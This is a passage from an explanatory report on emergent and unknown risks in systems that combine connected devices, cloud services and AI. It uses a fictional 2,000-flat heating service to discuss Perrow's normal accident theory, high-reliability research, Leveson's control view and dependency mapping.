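# Unforeseen risks in systems that combine AI, connected devices and cloud services: how they arise and how to assess them

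## What is being combined, and what "emergent" and "unknown" risk mean

Many services now combine three technologies: connected devices, cloud services and AI models. Connected devices, often called the Internet of Things, measure or act on the physical world. They include thermostats, door locks and irrigation valves. Cloud services are computers that a company rents out over the internet to store the devices' data, pass messages and run programs. AI models use the data to predict, decide or act. Together, these technologies allow a calculation in a data centre to open a valve in somebody's home.

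Builders of such a service usually test each part against its own specification, but parts that all meet their specifications can still cause harm together. This is called "emergent" risk. The harm may also be one that nobody had identified, which is called "unknown" risk. People often don't separate the two, but an assessor needs different methods for each.

### Devices, cloud services and models

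In *Networks of 'Things'*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Voas (2016) notes that the Internet of Things has no universally accepted definition. He describes it as involving sensing, computing, communication and actuation (turning a signal into a physical effect). He models every such network using five kinds of building block. A sensor measures a physical property. An aggregator is software that condenses many raw readings into fewer, more useful figures. A communication channel carries the data. An "external utility" is any outside product or service that the network uses, and a decision trigger produces the final result the network exists to deliver. NIST gives the example of a living-room light. Two motion detectors send data over Wi-Fi to an aggregator in the cloud, and the decision trigger turns the light off when the room is empty.

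Cloud services store and route data and do the heavier computing, so a device can be cheap and simple. But the device then depends on the cloud, so the light in that example needs a working internet connection to detect an empty room.

AI models can have more than one role in these systems. A forecasting model predicts a quantity, such as tomorrow's heat demand, and ordinary software acts on the prediction. A language model can also work as an AI agent, which takes actions through software tools as well as producing text. Voas counts people among the external utilities and observes that they can act like sensors by entering data by hand. A tenant who types "it's freezing in here" to an agent is doing this, though free text is much harder to interpret than a temperature.

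### A heating service for 2,000 flats

In the fictional example used throughout this report, a landlord runs the heating in 2,000 flats. Each flat has a temperature sensor, a motorised heating valve and a gateway, a small box that connects the other two to the internet. A forecasting model at one cloud provider sets each flat's target temperature every 15 minutes. A language-model assistant takes tenants' requests and can change the targets. All messages, in both directions, pass through one message service. The two harms that matter most are leaving a frail tenant in the cold and heating a flat until it is dangerous to stay in.

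Here is one command on a January morning, from reading to valve.

| Step | What happens | What the step depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Sense | The sensor measures 17°C in the living room | Battery, calibration, a spot away from radiators and draughts |
| Send | The gateway adds the time and flat number and sends the reading | Mains power, the internet line, a correct clock, a valid login |
| Route and store | The message service delivers the reading to a cloud database | Spare capacity, messages in the right order, the right flat number |
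| Decide | The forecasting model sets a target of 20°C | The cloud provider, the weather feed, the data used in training |
| Adjust | The assistant raises or lowers the target if the tenant has asked | A correct interpretation of the request, limits on permitted changes |
| Return | The message service carries the target back to the gateway | The same message service and internet line as before |
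| Act | The valve opens and hot water enters the radiator | Valve motor and battery, hot water from the building's boiler |

The model makes 96 decisions a day for each flat, or 192,000 for the whole estate, so nobody looks at more than a few of them. As NIST (2016) points out, the steps also need to be synchronised, because the blocks of such a network fire at specific times.

Voas lists what a sensor may return: no data, totally or partially flawed data, correct data, or data that are valid but stale. A missing reading leaves a visible gap, but a stale one can go unnoticed. Suppose a sensor's battery dies at 10 p.m., just after a reading of 21°C, and the database keeps supplying that value. The database and the forecasting model are both working as designed, but the model receives 21°C for each of its next 32 decisions, up to 6 a.m., and sets targets that keep the valve nearly shut.

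### Hazard, accident and risk

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions, such as a heating valve that stays shut through a freezing night. An accident is an event in which somebody comes to harm. The shut valve harms nobody if the tenants are away, but it leads to an accident if a frail tenant is asleep in the flat and falls ill from the cold. The distinction is useful because the landlord can control the valve but has little control over who is at home.

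Risk is harder to define. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) gives the common technical meaning, an estimate based on the probability of a bad event and the extent of its impact. *Black Swans* (2017), a Norwegian Oil and Gas Association report to which the risk researcher Terje Aven was a key contributor, defines risk more broadly as the consequences of an activity together with the uncertainty about them. On this view, a probability only partly describes a risk. The report writes it as P(A|K), the probability of event A given background knowledge K, and recommends that analysts judge how strong K is. For example, most people give heads a probability of one half both for an ordinary coin in front of them and for a hidden coin that may be abnormal, even though they know less about the hidden coin.

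The wider definition is useful when a system has shared parts. Suppose each flat has a 1 in 10,000 chance per winter of losing heat overnight through a fault in its own valve. Across 2,000 flats, the expected number of cold flats is 0.2 per winter, and if the faults are independent, there is roughly an 18% chance of at least one. Suppose instead that a single fault in the forecasting model, also with a 1 in 10,000 chance per winter, would leave all 2,000 flats cold on the same night. The expected number is again 0.2, but a repair team that can deal with one cold flat before breakfast cannot deal with 2,000. The Norwegian report criticises treating risk solely as probability multiplied by loss, which hides this sort of difference.

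### Emergence

An emergent risk comes from the interaction of parts, and nobody can find it by examining each part alone. This definition follows the usual account of emergent behaviour, which Darius and colleagues describe as behaviour of the whole system that arises through interaction and cannot be deduced or explained from the single components. They add that a system may not behave well even when its components do. The University of Florence's lecture slides *Distributed Real Time Cyber Physical Systems* (2018) give a stricter test, under which a phenomenon of the whole is emergent if and only if it is new compared with what any part does apart from its relations to other parts.

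Two invented rules for the heating service show how this works.

- The valve manufacturer's rule: if the temperature falls sharply, a window or door is probably open, so shut the valve for an hour to avoid heating the street.
- The forecasting team's rule: if a flat takes no heat for a full hour in freezing weather, the tenant has turned the valve off and gone away, so hold the flat at 12°C, enough to protect the pipes, until somebody asks for more.

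At seven on a freezing morning, a carer props the front door open while bringing in shopping. The temperature falls and the valve shuts. At eight the valve is ready to reopen, but the forecasting model has recorded a full hour without heat and cuts the target to 12°C. The flat is still at 16°C, so the valve stays shut. The tenant is 84 and does not use the app, so the service receives no request. By night the flat has cooled to 12°C, and the service holds it there.

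The harm occurs only when both rules are in place. With the valve rule alone, the flat goes without heat for an hour and recovers during the morning. Only a departing tenant would ever trigger the forecasting rule if the valve rule didn't exist. If the manufacturer had chosen a pause of 45 minutes, the two rules would have run together for years without trouble, so the tenant's safety depends on two numbers that two companies chose separately. A trial in October would not have revealed the problem either. SEBoK's *Emergence*, an article in an online reference work for systems engineers, makes the general point that some behaviours of a whole system only become apparent when it is placed in different environments.

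In *Emergent Misbehavior*, a set of slides from the research institute SRI, Rushby argues that when a complex system fails in a way that no one predicted from its components and design, the failure is probably just unexpected rather than emergent. A traffic jam, for example, looks emergent until someone adds to the model of a single car the rule that in heavy traffic a faster car cannot overtake and has to brake. The jam then follows from the model. Pearce (2023) is more pessimistic. In *Is Detrimental Unexpected IT Emergence Inevitable?*, published in a magazine for IT auditors, he argues that assessors may not have identified every component and relationship, so harmful surprises are not necessarily identifiable, let alone controllable.

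Rushby's position is more useful for assessment, and the heating rules support it, because anyone who reads the two rules side by side and considers a cold day can work out the result. The definition above allows for this, since it rules out finding the risk by examining parts one at a time but not by examining them together. Pearce's argument still has some force as a warning about scale. Ten rules make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and a real service has far more than ten rules, some of them in suppliers' software that the landlord cannot inspect.

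Emergent risk is also easy to confuse with systemic risk, a term from financial regulation that now appears in European AI law. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives scale as one criterion for systemic risk, meaning that the harm affects large portions of an entire system. One cold flat at 12°C is emergent but not systemic. The paper counts a single biased language model as a systemic risk when many employers and lenders rely on it. That risk may not be emergent, because a careful examination of the model alone might reveal the bias.

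### Four kinds of unknown

Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, popularised the distinction between "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns" in 2002. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) regard his categories as more fundamental than the better-publicised "black swan", Nassim Taleb's name for a rare, extreme surprise. Neither "unknown unknown" nor "black swan" specifies whose knowledge is at issue. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, makes this explicit by defining a black swan as an extreme event that is surprising relative to someone's knowledge or beliefs. He distinguishes three kinds because they call for different measures: events unknown to everyone, events unknown to the analysts but known to others, and events that the analysts judged too improbable to matter. Adding a fourth kind, from the economist Frank Knight, gives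 a scheme that fits the heating service.

Some dangers are known to someone but not to the assessor. The message service's engineers may know that after an interruption it delivers old messages late and out of order, so that yesterday's target can overwrite today's, but the landlord's assessor has never heard of this. Such dangers take the least work to discover, because the assessor only needs to find the people and documents that can explain them. They are also the easiest to overlook, because nothing prompts the assessor to ask.

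Other dangers are identified but then dismissed as too unlikely. For example, an assessor might consider a night when a valve sticks, a sensor gives stale readings, an alarm is missed and the caretaker is unreachable, then multiply four chances of 1 in 100 and dismiss the combination as a 1 in 100 million event. That calculation is correct only if the four failures are independent. Suppose that on one night in 100 a hard frost raises each chance to one half. The combination then has a probability of at least 1 in 1,600, more than 60,000 times the first figure. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association considers unforeseen combinations an important form of black swan, and gives the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout in the Gulf of Mexico as its example. Nobody had foreseen the combination of failures involved, although a blowout was an obvious event for any risk analysis. People misjudged pressure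 tests and missed fluid entering the well although it was visible in the log data, the diverter could not divert the gas, and the cutting valve failed to seal the well. Assessors can find wrongly dismissed dangers by recording the reason for each dismissal and having someone else challenge it.

A third sort of danger is familiar in kind but has no usable probability. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) distinguished three ways to arrive at a probability: calculating it from general principles, as with dice; using statistics from similar cases, as in fire insurance; and estimating it when there is no valid basis for grouping cases. He used "risk" more narrowly than we do above, only for what can be measured, and called the rest "uncertainty". His example of an estimate was a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory, a situation too unlike others for statistics on past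 cases to help.

The heating service has both kinds of danger that Knight distinguished, those whose probability can be measured and those whose probability can't. Valve motors fail in large numbers under similar conditions, so a maintenance log will give a decent failure rate. An assistant might also lower the heating when a tenant writes, "I'm away till Sunday but Mum's staying". That error is easy to list, but its frequency is hard to estimate because the wording varies from tenant to tenant and the supplier may replace the model before a log has built up. Knight accepted that the difference is one of degree, and that cases can always be grouped if similarity is defined loosely enough. Testing the assistant on thousands of requests would produce such a group, but the assessor would then have to argue that real tenants resemble the test. Hazard analysis can identify this kind of danger,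 testing can narrow the uncertainty about how often it occurs, and a design that keeps every flat above a safe minimum temperature makes the remaining uncertainty matter less.

Finally, some dangers are known to nobody. Knight described occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that one can hardly call them errors of judgment. The Norwegian report gives a new type of virus as an example. According to the report, such events are less likely where knowledge is strong and experience long, as in the petroleum industry. That reassurance applies less to a service that connects a new language model to thousands of valves. The report also describes a case in which evidence misled experts. Until about 1960, they accepted that natural gas could not explode in the open air. Experiments supported this belief, but they used too little gas. A trial in 20 flats could similarly mislead a landlord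 about how a system would behave in 2,000.

No method can list a danger that nobody knows about, so the remaining options are to limit the damage, whatever its cause, and to watch for early signs. The Norwegian report calls this ability "resilience" and notes that it is difficult to measure because the analyst has no defined event to start from.

Strictly, an unknown risk is a way of causing harm that the assessors have not listed. A danger they dismissed or could not assign a probability to does not qualify, however badly they judged it. The clash between the two heating rules does qualify, but it fits the scheme awkwardly. The valve manufacturer knows one rule and the forecasting team knows the other, but nobody knows the combination, so it formally belongs with the new virus among the dangers known to nobody. Yet the two teams would probably discover it if they spent an afternoon together.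 We cannot tell from any of these classifications how many emergent risks are like this, where people already hold all the necessary knowledge between them, but that number determines how much an assessor can hope to find before launch.

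## Why complexity makes accidents hard to foresee

In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have accidents that nobody could have anticipated, however careful the people who design and run them. If he was right, assessors cannot find every risk in such systems before launch. Safety researchers have disputed his argument, known as normal accident theory, ever since. Perrow had nuclear reactors and chemical plants in mind, but the heating service has many of the features that worried him.

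### Perrow's argument

An encyclopedia article by Perrow, *Accidents, Normal*, summarises the theory. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Nothing that people design, build and run is perfect. The design can be faulty, and so can the equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and environment.
2. Engineers know this, so they add safeguards such as backups, buffers and alarms.
3. Occasionally two or more failures, perhaps quite small ones, interact in a way that no designer or training course anticipated. Together they get past the safeguards and baffle the operators.
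4. If the parts also depend closely on one another, the trouble spreads before anybody works out what is happening.
5. Designers cannot remove this possibility from a highly complex system, so such an accident is "normal" for the system even if it is very rare.

Interactive complexity and tight coupling make accidents hard to foresee. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot easily see or understand. A tightly coupled system has little spare time or capacity and few alternatives, so a disturbance in one part quickly reaches others.

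Perrow developed the theory from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Four things failed, three of which had failed before, and the operators could easily have handled any of the four alone. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training and cut back the emergency cooling water, which made the accident worse. Over half the core melted, and Perrow thinks all of it could have melted if someone new had not arrived about two hours in and looked at the problem afresh.

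He lists the traits that make a system complex or tightly coupled. Several fit the heating service, but the one in the last row of this table does not.

| Trait | Effect | In the heating service |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect information | More complex | Staff see the last reported temperature, which may be hours old |
| Interacting controls | More complex | The valve's own rule, the forecasting model, the assistant and the tenant can all change the heating |
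| Shared connections | More complex | Every message passes through one message service |
| Only one method | Tighter coupling | A new target can reach a valve only through the cloud |
| Little spare staff | Tighter coupling | The repair team can visit only a few flats before breakfast |
| Delay is tolerable | Looser coupling | A flat takes hours to cool |

Extra time to respond to a problem helps only if somebody notices the problem before that time runs out. In the example of the carer and the open door, the flat took all day to cool. That ought to be a big advantage over a reactor, because it left plenty of time to help the tenant, but nobody was looking.

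Perrow also saw a dilemma in managing such systems. Tight coupling requires central control, because events move fast and only the people at the top can see the whole system. But complexity requires local control, because only the people close to the equipment can make sense of an odd interaction between small failures. He thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, for an organisation to have both, and found that risky systems mostly erred towards central control.

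The landlord has the same dilemma, because any rule about who may override the system will suit some failures better than others. If the service is holding one flat at 12°C, the best person to override it is a caretaker who knows that the tenant is 84 and at home. If a faulty update shuts 2,000 valves, the best person is an engineer who can see all of them at once, and caretakers who open valves by hand may make the fault harder to trace.

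Adding safeguards does not necessarily make a system safer, since each one is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. One of the four failures at Three Mile Island was in a newly installed safety device. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reject much of Perrow's theory but find this point about safeguards compelling. They cite the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where part of the core melted in 1966 after a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and stopped the flow of coolant.

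Suppose the landlord puts a second temperature sensor in every flat in case the first one fails. The software now needs a rule for when the two disagree, and it is set to use the average. In one flat, the new sensor is on a wall that hides a hot-water pipe, so it reads 25°C while the living room is at 15°C. The average is 20°C, which is the target, so the heating valve stays shut. With only the original sensor, the software would have heated the room. The second sensor still protects against a dead battery, so whether it makes tenants safer overall depends on how often each fault occurs.

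### Counting the combinations

Part of the difficulty is the number of combinations of parts to check. Suppose the heating service has 30 parts, counting types of device, software modules and outside services. A system of *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 435 for 30 parts, and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 groups of three, which is 4,060. It has 2ⁿ subsets of all sizes, which is about a billion. An assessor who checked one combination a minute without a break would finish the pairs in just over seven hours and the groups of three in under three days, but would need about 2,000 years for all the subsets.

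Even this leaves out many possibilities. If each of the 30 parts can be working, failed or sending stale data, the system has 3³⁰ possible states, roughly 200 trillion. The order and timing of events add more possibilities, as the length of the valve's pause did in the open-door example.

However, the number of combinations is a poor guide to danger, because most combinations are harmless. A flat battery in one building has nothing to do with a sticking valve in another. Good architecture also rules out many combinations. If designers divide the 30 parts into three groups of ten that can affect one another only through a few monitored links, there are 135 pairs within the groups instead of 435 overall, and about 3,000 subsets instead of a billion. The links need checking too, but that is manageable. Perrow himself recommends this kind of division in *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities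 of Complexity* (1999), despite its inefficiency.

The size of this reduction depends on how separate the parts really are. In the open-door example, the valve and the forecasting model exchanged no messages about the door, but they affected each other through the amount of heat the flat was using. A diagram of the software would not show that connection. Connected devices can affect each other in many such ways because they act on rooms, pipes and people. They may also depend on the same power supply or be exposed to the same hard frost.

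Whether a combination is harmless can also depend on luck. A gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, by the figures Perrow gives. The US government later calculated that the United States had experienced 17 releases with the same catastrophic potential in 20 years. None became another Bhopal, because other conditions were missing, which might include a particular wind direction or a nearby population that had no warning. An assessor who is inclined to dismiss a combination because it has never hurt anybody should therefore ask what prevented the harm and whether it will be there next time.

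### Tuned systems and mistaken beliefs

An assessor who could check every combination would still have to choose which disturbances to test for. Designers face the same choice, and it can make a system fragile. Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* describes systems that design or evolution has tuned to perform well despite a hazard. These systems cope well with the uncertainties their designers planned for, but are extremely sensitive to design flaws and unanticipated disturbances.

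The standard example is a forest where lightning starts fires, each fire burns every tree it can reach, and the owner leaves gaps as firebreaks. According to *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011), the best design for a known pattern of lightning has very unevenly spaced firebreaks and is extremely fragile if the pattern changes.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. A road divides 2,000 trees into equal western and eastern halves, and the owner can afford ten firebreaks. Nine fires in ten start in the west. If the owner puts *b* firebreaks in the west, they divide that half into *b* + 1 equal plots, and the remaining firebreaks divide the east into 11 − *b* plots. Each fire burns one plot, so the average loss per fire is:

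0.9 × 1,000/(*b* + 1) + 0.1 × 1,000/(11 − *b*)

The loss is smallest when *b* is 8. The table compares that design with an even split.

| Firebreaks | Average loss if 9 in 10 fires start in the west | Average loss if 9 in 10 start in the east | Largest possible fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 west, 2 east | 133 trees | 311 trees | 333 trees |
| 5 west, 5 east | 167 trees | 167 trees | 167 trees |

Tuning the forest to the usual pattern of lightning saves 33 trees per fire while that pattern holds. If the pattern reverses, the tuned forest loses nearly twice as many trees as the untuned one. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, a reply to Carlson and Doyle, finds that designs that avoid total ruin are more robust than fully tuned ones, even if the tuning contains no errors.

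*Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) uses the internet as an example closer to the heating service. The internet's servers withstand large swings in traffic but are highly sensitive to bugs in the network software. The landlord could create a similar weakness by stationing repair staff near the buildings whose valves stick most often. This is sensible for routine faults, but the staff would be in the wrong place if a faulty update shut the valves in all the other buildings. The service also has several companies, each tuning its own part. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* models this situation by replacing the forest's single designer with self-interested players.

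The forest model explains how a well-run system can be fragile, but it is weak evidence that any particular service is fragile. Carlson and Doyle link their mechanism to power laws, in which very large events are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. They acknowledge that other mechanisms also produce power laws, so finding one in a cloud provider's outage record would not show that tuning caused it.

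Engineers can also have good reasons for a belief about how the world works and still be wrong. The sociologist John Downer calls the resulting accidents "epistemic accidents". His example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost a large part of its cabin roof in flight in 1988. The designers had expected a crack in the aircraft's skin to open a small flap and release the air pressure safely. Instead, many tiny cracks along the same joint linked up. The experts who believed that natural gas could not explode in the open air made a similar mistake.

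These accidents can happen without a coincidence of failures, even in a simple system. Engineers can also learn something general from them, whereas the exact combination of failures at Three Mile Island may never recur. The forecasting team's rule for the heating service relies on such a belief, that a flat taking no heat for an hour in freezing weather is empty. An assessor who shares the belief could check every pair of rules and still see nothing wrong.

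### Organisations that seldom have accidents

Other researchers, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick, focused on organisations that did dangerous work but rarely had serious accidents. Their work, known as high-reliability research, covered two US aircraft carriers, air traffic control, utility grid management and firefighting teams. Roberts suggested counting an organisation as high-reliability if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not.

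*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists traits that Weick found in such organisations, including making safety a strategic priority, continuous training (often in simulators), backups, and a culture that keeps people alert to possible accidents. The organisations also seem to escape Perrow's dilemma, because their goals and culture are highly centralised while operators are largely free to make decisions on the spot.

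Dulac and colleagues doubt that this refutes Perrow, because they think these organisations were neither interactively complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, strictly limits what passes between them and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. The carrier studies took place in peacetime, when a captain could delay or divert aircraft. La Porte and Consolini themselves wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". By contrast, foam had been falling off the space shuttle's external tank for two decades and engineers still did not fully understand why. The shuttle had over 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, though some had backups, and more than 3,000 waivers allowed it to fly with unresolved problems.

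Dulac and colleagues also consider it too simplistic to say that everybody should agree on safety as a goal. Before the *Columbia* accident, NASA's managers called safety a priority but also gave shuttle employees screensavers that counted down to a space station launch.

This criticism seems right about what high-reliability research can prove, but the habits are still useful. The landlord can train caretakers for stuck valves and dead sensors, and can reward people for reporting near misses. Practice helps with familiar dangers like these. It's much less clear how to practise for a language model that its supplier may replace next month, since nobody at the landlord's office knows "almost everything technical" about it.

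Williams and Yampolskiy also report that Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the two theories by considering how organisations change over time. Good habits keep a system safe at first, but a long run without accidents makes people complacent, and local practice slowly drifts away from written procedure. When an emergency then requires close coordination, people are no longer ready for it. Caretakers who have learned that a low-temperature alarm usually means an open window may be drifting in this way. The Perrow article, which is more partisan, reports that Scott Sagan compared both theories with accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system and found high-reliability theory inadequate.

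### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that losses occur because the controls that should keep a system within safe limits are badly designed or badly enforced. Her hazard-analysis method, STPA, starts from this idea. She rejects the premise, largely shared by the two camps, that accidents begin with failures. In *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, she describes that traditional picture as a chain of failure events, such as water corroding a tank until the weakened metal gives way under pressure. The controls she has in mind include management as well as machinery, and Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) hold that organisational factors play a role in almost all accidents.

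Her approach suits the heating service better than Perrow's in one important respect. His "system accident" requires two or more failures to interact, but nothing failed in the open-door example. Dulac and colleagues point out that Perrow misses accidents of this kind because he focuses on failures. If we treat the example as a problem of control, the flaw is obvious. Two controllers could cut the heat, and neither had to check whether anybody was at home.

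They also reject the conclusion that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems. They argue that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which adds complexity. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify the design or loosen the coupling. And they can limit an accident's consequences without foreseeing every cause, as a ship's designer does by providing lifeboats.

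This is a strong reply to the claim of inevitability but a little unfair to Perrow, who also recommended simpler and more loosely coupled designs. The remaining disagreement is largely about how difficult and inefficient such redesign would be. Perrow expected it to be massive and inefficient, whereas Dulac and colleagues think that simpler designs can usually achieve the same basic goals. They are probably right about the heating service, since an ordinary thermostat can keep a flat above a minimum temperature without the cloud. There may be no equally simple solution for a nuclear reactor.

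### Testing the theory

In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins argues that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, that its poorly defined concepts make its scope unclear, and that it has very limited use for policy. He also thinks some of it is wrong.

Perrow's own account supports the first complaint. He says that the *Challenger*, Bhopal, Chernobyl and *Exxon Valdez* disasters were not truly system accidents, because people made large and avoidable mistakes in each. He calls accidents caused by component failure "vastly more frequent" than system accidents. An assessor who concentrated on unusual interactions and neglected worn-out valve motors would therefore be mistaken.

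The vagueness of normal accident theory is a bigger obstacle. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, an analysis based on an aviation example, notes that the interface between two parts can itself count as a part, so the heating service's 30 parts could as easily be counted as 15 or 60. The theory also seems hard to disprove. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that a past record without a normal accident cannot rule one out in future. The claim that accidents will happen eventually is of limited help to a landlord who wants to know about the next ten winters.

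Normal accident theory predicts that systems with more complexity and tighter coupling should have more accidents. Frederick Wolf tested this on American oil refineries in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001). As Sammarco explains in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, Wolf measured complexity by treating a refinery as a network of processing units, pipes and the points where they connect, then estimating the maximum number of states the whole plant could be in. Refineries that were both complex and tightly coupled had more accidental releases of hazardous material, and more fires and explosions.

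In *Normal accident theory validated*, Wolf (2002) examined coupling more closely in a sample of 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997. He found a statistically significant relationship between a refinery's available resources and its accidental releases (p = .01, meaning chance alone would produce a relationship at least this strong in about one in a hundred such samples). Wolf suggests that tight coupling may come from managers' budget decisions as well as the manufacturing process. A related paper, *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, also studied 70 refineries over those years. To its authors' surprise, capital spending on health, environment and safety had no significant relationship with releases or injuries.

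These studies make it more plausible that complexity and a lack of slack are dangerous, but they fall well short of validating Perrow's explanation. A plant with more possible states is usually bigger and has more pipes to leak, so it could have more releases even if no failures interacted. A count of releases also includes ordinary component failures, which Perrow expects to be far more common than system accidents. A better test would compare plants of similar size and classify each release by whether several failures had combined to cause it. A p-value also does not show the size of an effect, which someone deciding where to spend money would need to know.

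Sammarco, a researcher on mining safety, tried to measure complexity in a computerised system much closer to the heating service. The system used five sensors to control the lights in an office. He modelled its requirements as a network and calculated 15 measures, such as the number of independent paths from one point to another. Then 32 volunteers did three sets of tasks on a simulator, using both a more complex and a simpler version, and rated each from 1 to 5. He discarded four volunteers' answers as unreliable.

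Median predictability ratings were 2.4 to 2.6 for the complex version and 4.4 to 5.0 for the simpler one. Ratings of how well people could observe the system's state differed less, at 3.8 to 4.1 for the complex version and 4.4 to 5.0 for the simpler one. Perhaps the volunteers could see what the lights were doing but had trouble predicting what they would do next. Five of the 15 measures correlated with the ratings.

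This evidence is modest because it comes from one simulated system and a fairly uniform group of mostly technical people, and it measures opinions rather than accidents. But it does show that an assessor can compare the complexity of two designs before anyone builds them. Sammarco states that his measures do not give the probability that something will go wrong.

### Where AI belongs on Perrow's chart

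Perrow charted systems on two axes, with interactions running from linear to complex and coupling from loose to tight. Nuclear plants are complex and tightly coupled, dams are linear and tightly coupled, universities are complex and loosely coupled, and most manufacturing is linear and loosely coupled.

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) added AI to this chart in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* They considered AI highly complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems then connected one model to another. They expected future AI to be both, and concluded that a normal accident is only a matter of time.

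They rely on argument and examples, some of them weak. They mention that the language model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, but having many parameters is not the same as having unplanned interactions between a system's parts. They say Chernobyl happened very much as Perrow had outlined, but he did not regard it as a system accident. They also describe children who asked Amazon's Alexa for a song and got pornography, which could have been the failure of a single component.

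Their machine translation example is better. Older translation software worked in separate steps, and engineers could check the result of each one. A modern neural network does the whole job at once, so engineers can no longer check those intermediate results. This fits Perrow's idea of indirect information and limited understanding quite well.

The judgement about coupling is already out of date, because AI agents now often pass their results to other models and software. This happens in the heating service whenever the assistant changes a target the forecasting model set. Bianchi and colleagues suggest loosening such connections with a confirmation screen. The assistant could ask, "Shall I lower the heating to 14°C until Sunday?" and do nothing until the tenant agreed.

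Williams and Yampolskiy score each thing that an AI system controls separately, which is more useful than giving AI as a whole one place on the chart. An assessor grades coupling and complexity of interaction on three levels each, and a table converts the pair into a low, medium, high or catastrophic risk of a system accident. They rate the movements of a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner as medium risk, but its effect on the cleanliness of the floor as low risk. HAL 9000, the fictional computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, has high coupling and moderate complexity in its control of life support, which gives a high risk. Assessors also record how soon the AI's output takes effect, how visible the system's state is, how often people check it, and how easily they can correct a failure.

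These scores are the authors' judgements. They admit that the distinction between linear and complex interactions is ultimately subjective, and that finer grades of coupling would probably be arbitrary. For example, the forecasting model controls all 2,000 flats. One assessor might call the coupling high because a bad set of targets reaches every valve within 15 minutes, while another might call it medium because flats cool slowly. If both consider the interactions complex, the first assessor's score is "catastrophic" and the second's is "high".

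For a system with a medium risk or worse, they recommend reducing complexity around the AI and adding centralised control. But they also say that centralisation increases coupling, so following this advice could reduce one of Perrow's two dangers, complexity, while increasing the other.

The Roomba case shows the limits of such scoring for unknown risks. Williams and Yampolskiy estimated the worst damage by imagining that a malicious person had taken control of the robot, and arrived at a few hundred dollars, mostly for knocked-over furniture or a ruined machine. After they had written the section, a similar robot got tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free. The accident involved only one robot, in a system they had given a medium score, but they had not considered that people sometimes sleep on the floor. They added a footnote saying that the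 harm exceeded what they had thought possible.

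## Mapping the system and what its parts share

A dependency map lists the parts of a system and shows what each part depends on. It can be a drawing or a spreadsheet. An assessor can check how two parts interact only if both are on the map. The map is most useful for finding a safeguard that depends on the same thing as the part it backs up, because one fault could then disable both.

### Drawing the map

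The work goes roughly in this order:

1. List every type of device, every program and every outside service, along with whoever runs it. Invoices help, because a supplier that gets paid is probably doing something.
2. Draw the data, commands and power that pass between the parts. Include effects that travel through the building itself, such as the heat that linked the two rules in the open-door example.
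3. Add timing. For each reading or command, note how old it can be before it becomes dangerous to use, and which clock measures its age.
4. Add the services that people take for granted, such as login and electricity.
5. Imagine that each part has failed, and list what people would need in order to notice the failure, reach the part and restart it.
6. For each safeguard, follow the arrows back as far as possible and look for anything it shares with the part it backs up.

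System diagrams usually leave out the services that people take for granted. For the heating service, they include at least these:

| Dependency | What needs it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Name lookup, which turns a name such as "database" into a numerical address | Every program that contacts another | All the programs are running but cannot find one another |
| Login | Gateways, forecasting model, staff | Devices and people lose access together |
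| Certificates, files that prove a computer's identity until an expiry date | Gateways, message service | Gateways installed in the same week all disconnect on the same day |
| Update channel | Gateways, valves | A bad update reaches every flat, or a repair reaches none |
| Mobile network | Gateways' backup connection, caretakers' phones | The office loses contact with both |
| Model supplier | The tenants' assistant | The supplier withdraws or replaces the model |
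| Electricity | Gateways, boiler pumps, broadband equipment | Heat and communications stop together |
| Human support staff | Everything that needs a repair | The one person who understands the message service is on holiday |

Suppose the landlord has planned for two failures. If the forecasting model fails, office staff can set targets by hand on an override page. If a building's broadband fails, its gateways switch to a mobile connection, and the office can phone a caretaker to go and look. An ordinary diagram would show the model and the override page as separate boxes and probably omit the caretakers' phones.

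The arrows from the model and the override page both lead back to the same login service. The model logs in to fetch readings from the database, and staff log in to open the page. If the login service stops, the model can't set targets and staff can't open the override page that is meant to replace it.

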